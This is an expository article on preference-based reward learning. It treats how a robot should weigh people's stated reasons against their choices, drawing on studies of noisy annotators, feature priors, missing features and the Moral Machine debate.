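Some wrong answers can be detected without extra comparisons. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, point out that a learner can immediately recognise and ignore a named feature that doesn't differ between the two examples. A robot could include a few pairs with equal speeds and see whether its owner still says "speed". But an owner who says "the laptop" about two paths equally distant from it may be describing their general values, so rewording the question would be better than ignoring the answer.

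Pairs that differ in only one feature are also easier to make for some features than for others. The robot can run the same path at two speeds, but a path that passes farther from the laptop will often be longer or more curved as well. Still, a robot that favours pairs differing on few features, as Basu and colleagues' does, will collect some that nearly isolate one feature, even if no one planned them as tests.

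### Allowing for the most noticeable answer

The robot can also reduce the damage in advance, by assuming that some answers simply name whatever differs most visibly. Suppose a share *s* of answers are like this and the rest follow Basu's formula:

P(naming feature *i*) = (1 − *s*) × P(naming *i* under Basu's formula) + *s* × (1 if *i* is the most visible difference, otherwise 0)

This is a *mixture model* because it combines two ways of producing an answer. Paths A and B differ most visibly in speed. The table gives the odds that the owner strongly dislikes speed, given that they picked A and named speed.

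| Assumed share of answers that name the most visible difference | Odds for the dislike of speed |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6 to 1 |
| A quarter | 3.5 to 1 |
| Half | 2.3 to 1 |
| Three quarters | 1.7 to 1 |
| All | 1.4 to 1 |

In the last row, the answer adds nothing to the choice, since everyone would have said "speed". But an answer that names something less visible is still as informative as before. If the owner said "the laptop", that answer would favour the true weights by 197 to 1 both under Basu's formula and under the mixture with *s* at a half, because the factor of 1 − *s* applies equally to both kinds of person. It makes sense for the robot to learn more when the owner looks past the obvious answer.

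The model makes the robot slower to learn from people who name a visible feature because it decided their choice. If the robot sets *s* at a half, for example, someone who hates fast movement and says so will have to make more choices before the robot treats that answer as correct. The designer also has to decide which features count as visible. The model doesn't cover people who name the most plausible reason unless the designer adds a share for those answers too.

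*Finding the Signal in the Spam* (Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes FactorBT, a 2019 model that applies a similar mixture to choices. In FactorBT, a worker sometimes compares the items' real quality and sometimes responds to something irrelevant, such as an item's position on the screen. The model estimates from the data how prone each worker is to responding to irrelevant things. A robot could estimate *s* for its owner in a similar way, but only if the most visible feature isn't always the decisive one. When they are the same feature, naming the most visible one and reporting honestly produce the same answer.

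### Estimating how reliable a person is

Basu's team estimated reliability in its pilot. It first worked out each user's weights, then asked that user about new pairs in other driving environments and searched for the rationality coefficients that best explained the replies.

Companies that buy comparisons from hundreds of online workers face the same problem on a larger scale. They often test workers on questions with known answers, but preferences have no known answers. Shejole's team instead estimates the rewards and each worker's reliability from the comparisons alone, using an algorithm that alternates between the two and updates each from the current estimate of the other. Reliability runs from 1 for a worker who follows the Bradley-Terry formula, through 0 for one who clicks at random, to −1 for one who tends to pick the worse option. In the team's experiments, the algorithm performed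 well even when many workers were spammers.

Comparisons alone cannot determine the scale or sign of the rewards. The predictions depend only on the product of a worker's reliability and the gap in reward, so doubling every reward and halving every reliability changes nothing. Shejole and colleagues deal with this by fixing the overall size of the rewards. Flipping the sign of every reward and every reliability also leaves the predictions unchanged. A crowd of mostly honest workers would therefore produce the same data as a crowd with opposite preferences that mostly answers backwards, and telling them apart requires assuming that most workers are honest.

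A single reliability score also describes scattered mistakes better than consistent ones. If the mug's owner names features at random, each of the three should come up about a third of the time, and the chance of ten "speed" answers in a row is about 1 in 59,000. An owner who always says "speed" is clearly not answering at random, and a single score can't describe that pattern.

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) uses a more detailed description of each annotator. It estimates a table, called a *confusion matrix*, of how often the annotator gives each label for each possible true preference. For feature answers, one entry could be how often the owner says "speed" when the laptop decided the choice, which is the habit the robot needs to estimate. But the table would need nine entries for three features and 49 for Basu's seven driving features. The robot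 also never observes which feature was decisive and has to infer it from the choices.

Another option, proposed in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), is to score annotators on how consistently they answer when the timing, wording and order of the options change. More consistent annotators' answers would then count for more in training. This should catch people who aren't paying attention, but an owner who wrongly names speed every time would get a perfect score.

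### Waiting for repeated reports

A learner could ignore a feature answer until it has received the same one several times. Dasgupta and Sabato worked out when this succeeds for a learner that classifies examples. The learner guesses what kind of animal it has been shown and points to an earlier animal of that kind. If the guess is wrong, the teacher gives the right kind and names a feature that the new animal has and the earlier one lacks, such as stripes if the learner mistook a zebra for a horse. Some animals, such as the platypus, are exceptions, and the teacher may say anything about them.

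The learner keeps a list of rules, each built around one example:

1. When the teacher corrects a prediction, the learner adds one to the count of the named feature for the rule that failed.
2. Once that count exceeds *s*, the learner adds a condition to the rule, that the feature must be absent. Here *s* is the largest number of exceptions that could share the same wrong feature, so at least one of the reports must have come from an ordinary animal.
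3. The learner deletes any rule that collects too many conditions, or whose reports are spread over too many features, because only a rule built around an exception can end up that way.

If the teacher sorts the animals into *m* groups and there are at most *k* exceptions, the learner makes no more than this many wrong predictions:

(*m* + *k*) × ((*s* + 1) × (*m* − 1) + *k* + 2)

With 5 groups and 10 exceptions, the limit is 360 if at most two exceptions share a wrong feature, and 840 if all ten do. The number of features doesn't appear in the formula, so the learner can consider thousands of them without raising the limit. Taking every report at face value and adding rules to accommodate the exceptions can be much worse. Dasgupta and Sabato give a case in which doing so would turn one group into more groups than there are features.

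The guarantee is most useful when wrong answers are spread across many features. Dasgupta and Sabato think it reasonable to assume that exceptions won't usually share a feature unless someone has corrupted the answers in a coordinated way. But when people explain their preferences, many wrong answers could name the same noticeable feature without coordination. If the mug's owner says "speed" whenever the paths differ visibly in speed, *s* is as large as the number of wrong answers, so repeating the answer doesn't make it more credible.

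### Flagging answers that don't fit

The robot could also fit weights to the choices and then find the feature answers that would be very unlikely under those weights. It could ignore those answers or ask the owner about them again.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) applies this idea to comparisons by giving each one its own reliability value. A value of 1 means the recorded answer reflects the true preference, 0 means it is reversed, and 0.5 means it carries no information. With a separate value for every answer, any set of preferences could be made to fit the data by marking the conflicting answers as wrong. The method therefore has to assume that most answers are reliable and penalise the model for treating them as unreliable. Similarly, if most of an owner's feature answers are wrong in the same way, a robot that fits its weights to choices and answers together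 may flag the few correct answers as wrong.

Filters of this kind can also fail when the errors follow a pattern. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained three simulated robots to walk or run, using comparisons from a simulated teacher that answered between 10% and 40% of them wrongly. The errors were random in one condition and concentrated on certain pairs of movements in eight others, such as pairs that looked alike, differed greatly in the force applied at the joints, or were ones for which the learner's predictions were uncertain. The robots used a filter called RIME, which accepts answers close to the learner's predictions and reverses some of those far from them.

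With 10% errors, the robots performed worse under patterned errors than under random ones in 20 of the 24 combinations of robot and pattern. Each result is an average of only five runs, and the runs varied widely, so many of the differences could be chance. But errors on pairs the learner is unsure about are hard to filter because they don't conflict with any confident prediction. Li and colleagues also compared RIME with three methods that don't filter. RIME was not the best method in 94% of the tests on one robot, and in 63% and 56% on the other two.

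Some patterns of error did less harm than random errors. One of the robots walked better at every error rate when the mistakes fell on pairs with very different joint forces than when they were random, perhaps because the filter could flag all such pairs as suspect. In another test, the teacher for a pole-balancing task was a small vision-language model that got 46% of its comparisons wrong. The learner still did far better than with the same rate of random errors, because most of the mistakes were about nearly identical images. Similarly, a mug owner who picks the wrong one of two almost equal paths does little harm.

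These experiments involved no human teachers and concerned wrong choices rather than wrong explanations. They are relevant because the robot checks explanations against choices. If a path's conspicuous slowness sways both the owner's choice and their answer, the two will agree and the robot will have no mismatch to detect.

### Comparing written explanations with real choices

The largest comparison of people's explanations with the options they chose between comes from research on language models. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method called WIMHF for finding the features in datasets where people choose between responses from an AI system or a forum. It works in three steps:

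1. The program converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts one response's list from the other's. It then trains a *sparse autoencoder*, a small neural network that reconstructs each difference from a few features. There are 32 features in total, and about four are active for any one pair.
2. A language model looks at five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "uses emojis". Movva's team keeps the description only if another model can use it to tell which response has more of the feature.
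3. A regression estimates how much each feature raises or lowers a response's chance of being chosen, after allowing for length.

In one of the datasets, Community Alignment, people also explained their choices in writing. WIMHF never used these explanations. Movva's team had a language model judge whether each of 5,000 explanations mentioned any of the four active features for that pair. The model found a match for 60.4% of them, compared with 33.3% when the team substituted four random inactive features.

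So people often mention something that differs between the responses, but this doesn't show that they name what decided their choice. The active features are the ones on which the two responses differ most, whether or not they affect anyone's preference. The judge was also told to ignore direction, so praise for a discussion of AI would match the feature "does not discuss AI". The mug's owner would pass this test by saying "speed", because the paths differ in speed, even though speed counted against the chosen path.

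An explanation that matched nothing isn't necessarily wrong either. The judge was told to reject loose matches. One person praised a plan for a 20-minute film as the most structured response, while WIMHF's top feature for that response was a focus on time management. Another liked a restaurant recommendation for its locally sourced ingredients, while the top feature was a culturally specific framing. Both people gave sensible reasons, and the program had picked out something else in the text.

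The features also miss much of what people care about. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5, they predicted choices with an average score of 0.672, while a language model trained directly on the choices reached 0.766. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their representation of a text is unlikely to capture whether it is correct. Yet correctness is one of the commonest reasons people give. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected brief justifications for more than 40,000 comparisons of AI responses, and 49.4% contained words such as "accurate" or "missing". A program without a feature for correctness would fail to match many of these, however honest they were. (Justifications also reflect instructions. Annotators who compared computer code had been told to check that it contained enough comments, and they mentioned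 length or detail more often than others did.)

A check against the average person's weights would cause further false alarms. In Community Alignment, annotators overall strongly prefer bulleted lists to paragraphs, but Movva's team estimates that 18% prefer paragraphs. If one of them gave that as a reason, it would seem to conflict with the pooled choices. Checking each person against their own choices would be fairer, but the team found too little data per annotator to estimate many personal weights reliably.

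Even a person's own choices can be misleading. Responses that emphasised environmental sustainability lost heavily in this dataset, although 75% of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. Movva's team noticed that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request, as when someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event and the response promoted renting clothes. An annotator who cares about the environment could reject all of these responses, and a program would wrongly infer that they dislike the topic.

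A record of what people looked at could provide a separate check. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) blurred the text of 1,000 pairs of responses so that annotators had to move the mouse over the words to read them. People often skipped the end of a response, especially the one they rejected. If someone praised a detail in a passage they had never uncovered, that detail could not have been their reason. The researchers didn't run this test, and the reasons their annotators chose from, such as "more helpful", were too broad for it.

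### Features that never vary or always move together

When two options have the same value for a feature, choosing between them doesn't show how much a person weighs that feature, so comparison data can test only answers about features that differ within pairs. Movva and colleagues call these features a dataset's *measurable preferences*.

How a designer produces the options determines which of people's explanations anyone can check. In the datasets Community Alignment and PRISM, people received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style and in whether they engaged with topics such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four responses with diverse values, so they differed more in content. An explanation might therefore be testable in only one of the two datasets.

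A wrong answer can also go undetected when two features always vary together. Suppose that in every pair the robot shows, the path that is farther from the laptop is also smoother, and the difference in smoothness is always half the difference in distance, as it is for paths A and B. The owner's weights of 3 on distance and 1 on smoothness then favour path A by 3 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.2 = 1.4. For someone who doesn't care about the laptop and has a weight of 7 on smoothness, the total is also 7 × 0.2 = 1.4. These two people would make the same choice on every pair, so if the owner wrongly says "smoothness", the choices won't show that the answer is wrong.

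Tien, He and colleagues (2022) published an early systematic study of this problem in preference learning, *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons each. The learned rewards predicted between 93% and 98% of new comparisons correctly, which would usually be taken to show that they had identified the features that mattered.

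In one task, a robot had to feed a person with a spoon. Most of the example movements approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon forward usually also brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward favoured moving forward, even past the mouth and behind the person's head. Robots trained on it fed the person successfully 60% of the time, compared with 99% for robots trained on the true reward. Yet the faulty reward correctly predicted 97.6% of the test comparisons, because moving forward usually meant moving closer to the mouth in the test data too.

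Tien and colleagues found that irrelevant features in the learner's input and noise in the simulated people's choices often made such mistakes worse. In two of the noisy conditions, the learned reward predicted test comparisons at least as well as one trained on perfect choices, but led to far worse behaviour. Accurate predictions on familiar pairs therefore don't show that a robot has the right features, or that an owner's answer fits those pairs for the right reason.

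One remedy Tien's team suggests is to ask people which features matter and which are spurious. Their answers are most useful when their choices can't separate the features, but then the choices also can't show that an answer is wrong. To find out, the robot needs a pair in which the features don't go together, such as a smooth path close to the laptop and a jerky one far away. For the feeding robot, somebody would have had to include movements behind the person's head, and a designer may not think of that until the robot has gone there.

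## How much weight to keep on features nobody named

If the mug's owner never mentions the laptop, the robot still has to start from some belief about how much the laptop matters. People often leave out things they care about, so assuming the laptop doesn't matter at all is risky. But a robot that stays uncertain about everything it can measure will need many more answers before it can carry the mug well.

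### Why zero is different from nearly zero

A learner updates its prior by multiplication, so if every nonzero weight on a feature starts with a probability of zero, no number of answers can raise that probability.

For example, suppose the laptop's true weight is 3, and the robot gets ten noisy readings of it that average 3. Each reading has a variance of 1, so it is typically off by about 1. The prior is a bell curve centred on zero, and its variance sets how far from zero the robot expects the weight to be. The best estimate after *n* readings is:

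estimate = average reading × (*n* × prior variance) / (*n* × prior variance + 1)

| Prior variance | Estimate after ten readings | Readings needed to reach 2.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |
| 0.1 | 1.5 | 90 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 9 |

A prior of exactly zero also affects which questions the robot asks. A robot that plans its own questions picks the pair of paths whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. It has no uncertainty about a weight fixed at zero, so it has no reason to test that weight. If the owner keeps choosing paths that avoid the laptop, the robot will attribute those choices to something else, such as smoothness.

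A looser prior also causes errors, because noise leads the robot to give some weight to features that don't matter. Suppose the robot also measures 20 unnamed features with a true weight of zero, and gets ten readings of each. The table shows the expected squared error, summed over the unnamed features.

| Prior variance | Error if the owner omitted nothing | Error if the owner also omitted a feature with weight 3 |
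|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.8 |
| 1 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

By this measure, a variance of 0.1 is better than zero if the chance of such an omission is above about 7%, and a variance of 1 is the best of the three if the chance is above about 54%. These thresholds rise as the robot measures more irrelevant features.

Comparisons are also much less informative than these readings. The best pair for measuring a weight of 3 would differ by 0.8 units in distance from the laptop and in nothing else. Even with such pairs, the robot would need about 20 comparisons to learn as much as it would from one reading.

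Finding out whether the laptop matters at all takes fewer questions. The owner would pick the farther path in such a pair 92% of the time, and someone who didn't care about the laptop would pick it half the time. Four picks of the farther path in a row would therefore favour the explanation that the owner cares by 11 to 1. But asking four questions about each of 21 unnamed features would take 84 questions, which is more than most owners would answer.

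### Answers that change the odds

Daee, Peltola and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge Elicitation via Sequential Probabilistic Inference for High-Dimensional Prediction*, used a prior with two parts. A feature's weight is either exactly zero or drawn from a bell curve around zero, and the prior sets the probability of each case. Statisticians call this a *spike-and-slab* prior. The person says whether the feature is relevant, and the model assumes that this answer is correct with probability π. If a feature starts with a 30% chance of mattering, one answer changes that chance as follows:

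| Assumed reliability (π) | After "relevant" | After "not relevant" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 30% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 16% |
| 0.95 | 89% | 2% |
| 1 | 100% | 0% |

Only the last row makes a wrong "not relevant" permanent. If π is 0.7 and the owner wrongly says that the laptop is not relevant, the ten readings that average 3 would still make the robot practically certain that the laptop matters, because they would be so improbable if its weight were zero. With a bell curve of variance 1, the estimate would be 2.7, compared with 1.5 for the single bell curve of variance 0.1. If the readings averaged zero instead, the laptop's chance of mattering would fall to 5%. The two-part prior therefore works well for people who care a lot about a few features and not at all about the rest.

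Daee and colleagues tested the method by predicting star ratings from the words in kitchen appliance reviews. Ten students and researchers marked 824 words and phrases from the reviews as relevant, not relevant or uncertain. The program had 100 reviews to learn from and looked up one mark at a time, with π set to 0.7. For all ten people, predictions improved faster when the program looked up the words it expected to be most informative than when it picked words at random.

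Another test used restaurant reviews and simulated answers to compare asking about features with collecting more reviews. Lowering the average squared error from 1.20 to 1.18 took 25 well-chosen answers, 12 well-chosen extra reviews or 94 randomly chosen extra reviews. The improvement is small, but it suggests that asking about features can be worthwhile when new data are hard to get.

People in these tests judged which words generally go with high or low ratings. Daee and colleagues distinguish this from learning someone's preferences, and the study does not show how often people are right about their own reasons. *Approximate Bayesian Computation with Domain Expert in the Loop* (2022), which uses the same model of yes-or-no answers, suggests a π close to 1 for experts who already know the subject. A designer has less reason to set π that high for an owner explaining a choice between two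 paths.

The method can also recreate a prior of nearly zero if the robot keeps asking the same question and treats the answers as independent. If the owner said "not relevant" about the laptop ten times, the laptop's chance of mattering would fall from 30% to about 1 in 11,000. As with repeated feature answers, the robot should count the ten answers as little more than one.

A similar problem arises if the robot shows the owner its own estimate first. *User Modelling for Avoiding Overfitting in Interactive Knowledge Elicitation for Prediction* (2017) assumes that people combine the estimate they see with what they already know, so it removes the estimate's influence from their answers. If the program shows an 80% chance that a feature matters and the person says 90%, the answer counts as evidence of 2.25 to 1, not 9 to 1. If the person repeats "80%", the answer adds no evidence. According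 to the review *Prior knowledge elicitation* (2021), modelling the expert's behaviour significantly improved performance in a task of this kind.

A system can ask about more than whether a feature is relevant. *Improving drug sensitivity predictions in precision medicine through active expert knowledge elicitation* (2017) also models answers about whether a feature raises or lowers the outcome, and models the reliability of those answers separately. For the mug's owner, such an answer would show whether speed counted for or against path A, which Basu's feature query doesn't cover.

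This leaves open how to treat a feature the owner doesn't mention. In *A Mathematical Optimization Approach for Expert-Informed Bayesian Best Subset Selection* (2026), experts give each feature a probability of belonging in the model, where 0 means they are almost certain it doesn't belong and 0.5 means they have no view. Experts can also compare the importance of two features, and any comparison they leave blank adds no information. Peng's swaps treat an unmentioned feature more like one rated 0, but people leave out so much that it should be treated more like one rated 0.5.

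### Noticing that no listed feature fits

No choice of prior will help if the robot's list lacks the feature that matters, such as the mug's tilt. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) looked for a way to detect such gaps.

Their robot estimates the rationality coefficient together with the weights, whereas most learners fix it in advance. The coefficient is high for weights that explain what the person did. If the person's behaviour looks close to random under every set of weights, the coefficient is low for all of them, which suggests that a feature is missing. The robot then mostly keeps its prior, because behaviour that looks random is weak evidence about the weights.

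Twelve people moved a robot arm holding a cup from a shelf to a table. The robot's list of features contained efficiency, closeness to the table and distance from a laptop. When people tried to avoid the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations gave a high coefficient for the correct weights. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own body, which wasn't on the list, the coefficient was low for every set of weights.

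But two other cases went less well. In one, from a different starting position, some people who moved the cup away from their body also moved it away from the laptop, so the robot concluded with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. In the other, people tried to keep the cup close to the table, which was on the list. They lowered it gradually, but the robot's formula gave the best score for lowering it immediately, so good demonstrations looked noisy. The robot did identify the right feature when it used all 12 demonstrations together.

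A missing feature can go unnoticed when it varies together with a listed one, and a listed feature can seem to be missing when the robot measures it differently from how people think about it. Comparisons also give the robot less information, because each answer is only a choice between two paths and can look like an ordinary mistake. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that this confusion becomes more likely as the robot considers more possible reward functions, and that resolving it may take much more human input.

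The same test could help with features that the robot measures but whose weights it has fixed at zero. If the weight on the laptop feature is fixed at zero and the owner keeps avoiding the laptop, the choices may look random under the remaining features. When the coefficient is low, the robot could reconsider the features it has ruled out before asking for a new one.

In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020), when a coefficient is below a set threshold, the robot asks the person to teach the missing feature by guiding its arm. The robot adds the new feature to its list with a weight of zero, then goes back to the correction it couldn't explain and updates the weight. Starting at zero is harmless because the first update can change the weight.

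Twelve people tried teaching three features in a simulator, with ten movements for each. Their features were much closer to the intended ones than untrained features were, and the difference from features taught by the researchers wasn't statistically significant. Rewards built on them were also more accurate than ones learned from expert demonstrations of the whole task. However, the participants all had technical backgrounds, and the researchers told them which features to teach. An owner who overlooked the laptop would first have to realise that a feature was missing. Bobu and colleagues also doubt that people would know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

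### A different prior for each kind of feature

Merker, Walker and Bobu treat features differently depending on how well the person has already taught them. Their earlier study, *Robots That Know What to Ask*, detects poorly taught features from a person's demonstrations. If someone takes care to stay away from the laptop, the distance should be similar every time, and if they aren't paying attention to it, it should vary widely. The method works as follows:

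1. A language model reads a description of the task and removes the features it judges irrelevant.
2. The robot calculates how much each remaining feature varies across the demonstrations.
3. It compares this variation with simulated demonstrations in which the demonstrator either pursued the feature or ignored it.
4. It picks the set of poorly taught features that best explains the variation, and asks for new demonstrations that focus on them.

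In October 2026, Merker and colleagues replaced the extra demonstrations with comparisons in *Asking Smarter Questions*. Before the first comparison, the robot sets a prior for three groups of features:

| Group | Centre of the prior | Strength of the prior |
|---|---|---|
| Well taught | The estimate from the demonstrations | As confident as the demonstrations justify |
| Poorly taught | Zero | None, so the prior is flat |
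| Judged irrelevant | Zero | Depends on the language model's votes |

For the third group, the language model labels each feature relevant or irrelevant ten times, and the majority label decides. The robot then multiplies the share of "irrelevant" labels by the typical strength of its beliefs about the well-taught features, measured as precision (1 divided by the variance).

Suppose the typical precision is 10 (a variance of 0.1) and a feature's true weight is 3. If all ten votes go against the feature, ten readings averaging 3 bring the estimate to 1.5, as before. If only six do, the same readings bring it to 1.9, and with a flat prior they bring it to 3. These figures ignore the method's cap on the overall size of the weights. Readings can therefore still correct the estimate after a unanimous vote, but they could not if the feature had been deleted.

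The robot is now mostly uncertain about the poorly taught features, so if it picks the most informative question, it will tend to ask the person to compare paths that differ on those features. It can also show a message before the comparisons: "The robot is uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop. Please focus on this feature when comparing the two trajectories."

### What the simulations and the user study found

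Merker and colleagues simulated an arm carrying a utensil near a stove and an arm carrying coffee past a laptop. Each scene had four features that mattered and four that didn't. The simulated person gave ten demonstrations while ignoring one or two of the features that mattered, which made 20 combinations of ignored features across the two scenes. The researchers then averaged the true reward of the 20 paths that the robot ranked highest.

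Averaged over all 20 combinations, the new prior did 13.0% better than standard preference learning after five questions and 11.3% better after ten. These averages are a better guide to what a designer should expect than the largest gain, 30.8%, which came after four questions in a single combination where the person had ignored both their distance from the utensil and whether it pointed at them.

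A version that only pulled the irrelevant features towards zero beat the standard method but did worse than the full prior. Much of the benefit therefore came from discarding what the demonstrations had wrongly suggested about the poorly taught features. This supports staying uncertain about a feature the person may have overlooked, even when the data seem to show it has little weight.

The user study had 12 participants and used the coffee scene. The researchers told them the robot should keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and stay away from the laptop and the person. Each participant tried the old and new priors, both with and without the message. In each of these four combinations, they did two tasks of ten comparisons, one with the laptop poorly taught and one with the person poorly taught.

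The prior and the message each significantly improved the learned reward. With both, the average gain was 5.8 times the standard deviation of participants' gains. That ratio was 1.4 with the prior alone and 1.6 with the message alone. This ratio depends on how consistent the gains were as well as how large, but a separate test confirmed that the prior and the message strengthened each other.

People also found the comparisons easier with the message, and their average workload rating fell from about 25 to 17 out of 100. But they didn't significantly prefer any of the four combinations. One participant was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others, and another liked balancing them without guidance.

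These results are encouraging, but the study made the robot's task easier in two ways. The researchers gave the robot the correct grouping of features, so it couldn't misjudge a feature as irrelevant. They also simulated the demonstrations, so nobody in the study had overlooked a feature on their own.

### When the list or the verdict is wrong

The new prior cannot represent a feature outside the candidate set. A listed feature can also be a poor substitute for what people mean. In a kitchen test with a real robot arm, distance to the stove was measured to the centre of its cooktop, so the arm could pass close to the stove's edge and still seem to be a safe distance away.

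One way to extend the list is to read what people write about their choices. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) points out that methods based on language models usually score a fixed set of features, and argues for discovering new ones in people's written reasons. This could add tilt to the list only if the owner mentions it.

Wrongly marking a feature as irrelevant is a different problem, because it can repeat the owner's omission. The language model's instructions make this more likely, since it has to judge what a typical person would consider necessary for the task and mark a feature as irrelevant if its effect is unclear. If someone cares about an unusual feature, such as how close the mug gets to a fragile scale model on the desk, the language model could discard it at this step. In the simulations, the irrelevant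 features had a true weight of zero, so marking one of them as irrelevant was always correct.

Ten votes from the same model also protect less than they seem to. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) asked language models to estimate the weights in statistical models and found that their errors correlated at 0.93 to 0.99 across repeated draws, and at 0.89 to 0.99 between two companies' models. Those were numerical estimates, not votes on relevance, but if votes behave similarly, a unanimous verdict may be one mistake repeated ten times. It would be safer to cap the strength of the prior however the vote goes, and to ask the owner about a few of the rejected features.

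### What a message can hide

When the robot shows the message, the learner assumes that people attend only to the features the message names, and treats their answers as carrying no information about any others. Owners who follow the message therefore can't reveal another concern, and the learner will misread the answers of those who ignore it. If the robot rejected the laptop by mistake and only asks questions with messages about other features, the answers can't directly correct the laptop's weight, so the mistake is almost as permanent as it would be with a prior of exactly zero.

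Suppose the message asks the mug's owner to focus on speed when comparing paths A and B. An owner who considered only speed would pick path A 38% of the time, because A is slower and the owner slightly likes speed. An owner who still considered all three features would pick it 71% of the time. The learner would attribute those choices to speed alone, and over many answers its estimate of speed's weight would approach −0.9, although the true weight is +0.5.

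The message can also do harm when people follow it. In the simulations with one poorly taught feature, the robot's performance with the message peaked after a few questions and then declined. The weight on the named feature kept growing, and the cap on the overall size of the weights forced the others to shrink. The answers gave no information about how to balance the named feature against the others.

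Demonstrations changed in a similar way in Merker and colleagues' earlier study, in which 12 people guided a real robot arm. When the robot asked them to focus on the arm's distance from a person, its distance from the laptop varied 3.36 times as much as when the robot gave no guidance, although they knew that the laptop mattered too. When the robot said it was uncertain about the laptop, some people took this as a request to keep the arm as far away as possible, while others took it as a request to show a safe working distance and ended up keeping the arm closer than they had without the request.

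Merker and colleagues suggest widening the message as the robot becomes more certain about the named features, but they haven't tested when to do this or whether changing the instructions would confuse people. A simpler precaution is to leave out the message for some comparisons and assume the owner is considering everything. Some of those pairs should differ on features nobody named, including the ones the language model rejected.

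## Which to follow when a stated feature and a choice disagree

A person's explanation of a choice can be wrong about what caused it and still be a good instruction. Suppose the mug's owner picks the slower path A, names speed as the reason, and adds that slow is safer with a toddler in the house. Over the next week, the owner keeps choosing the faster of two otherwise identical paths, usually when late for work. Those choices contradict the answer, but the owner might blame them on impatience and still want the robot to follow the answer.

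Some researchers treat people's choices as their preferences. Others give priority to what people endorse on reflection. A third group doubts that either kind of preference is fully formed before someone asks about it.

### The case for following choices

Reward learning follows choices by default. It defines the true weights as the ones that generate a person's choices, so a person's answer about which features matter is only evidence about those weights. The best argument for this is that choosing forces people to make trade-offs. A choice between two paths shows how much safety or speed someone will give up for the other, which they don't reveal by saying that both matter. The owner can also name a respectable feature without consequence, but has to wait longer for a mug after choosing the slower path.

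Choices aren't necessarily the better record, though. Cash and Oppenheimer found that people's stated weights changed less from one day to the next than the weights fitted to their choices.

An honest answer can also look wrong if the person doesn't choose by a weighted sum, as Morris and colleagues pointed out about older research. In *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about which patients should receive a kidney. Ten used thresholds or otherwise didn't count a feature in proportion to its size. *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* proposes models that apply a learned rule to each feature before combining the results, for example with Bradley-Terry.

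The mug's owner might worry about the laptop only when the mug comes within 20 centimetres of it. If most paths stay farther away than that, distance will probably get a small weight in the robot's weighted sum. When a path comes too close and the owner correctly says "the laptop", the robot will treat the answer as a mistake.

### Cars that ignore gender

Self-driving cars provide the best-known case for putting stated values first. Researchers used a website, the Moral Machine, to ask people whom such a car should spare in an unavoidable crash, and collected about 40 million decisions. People tended to spare women over men, the young over the old, and people of high status over people of low status.

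In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) objected that making people choose which group to save gave them no way to ask for equal treatment. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how cars should be programmed. About half had to pick a group to save, and when the groups were men and women, 87.7% picked women. The rest could also choose to treat both groups equally, and 97.9% did.

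A learner that pooled the forced answers using the Bradley-Terry formula would infer a reward gap of about 2 in women's favour, more than twice the gap between the mug's two paths. Yet when people could choose equal treatment, almost none of them wanted a car to act on that gap. Bigman and Gray ask what would happen if the website made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might reveal a racial bias, but people still wouldn't want to share the road with racist cars.

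The Moral Machine's researchers, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), replied that the first two options in Bigman and Gray's question mentioned killing and the equal option didn't. A car that would "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" also treats them equally, but sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had tried a less flattering wording in a second study, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. However, 92.6% still wanted cars to ignore gender.

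Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from the website. After 13 decisions, users could open a page with a slider for each of nine features, such as age or gender. Each slider started at a rough estimate of the user's preference, based on their choices, and the midpoint meant equal treatment. The researchers analysed the final slider positions for the 585,531 people who had moved at least one.

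For gender and fitness, the most common final slider position was equality, and the choices had shown only weak preferences. For age, people still favoured the young, although about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants had wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally. Social status was the only feature with a clear gap. People's choices favoured those of high status, while their slider positions favoured equality, and Awad and colleagues think users would be unhappy if cars acted on that bias.

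The starting positions may have kept some sliders close to the choices, so the disagreement could be larger than the sliders show. On status, though, people had a chance to correct an estimate of their own bias, and many did, which is good evidence for following the stated value. The results for age are a reason for caution, because what people endorsed depended heavily on how the researchers asked.

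### Deciding which features may count

A designer can also use both sources, taking the features from people's statements and the weights from their choices. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, tried this for kidney exchanges, in which patients with willing but incompatible donors swap donors. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that allows the most transplants, and the researchers used people's values only to break ties.

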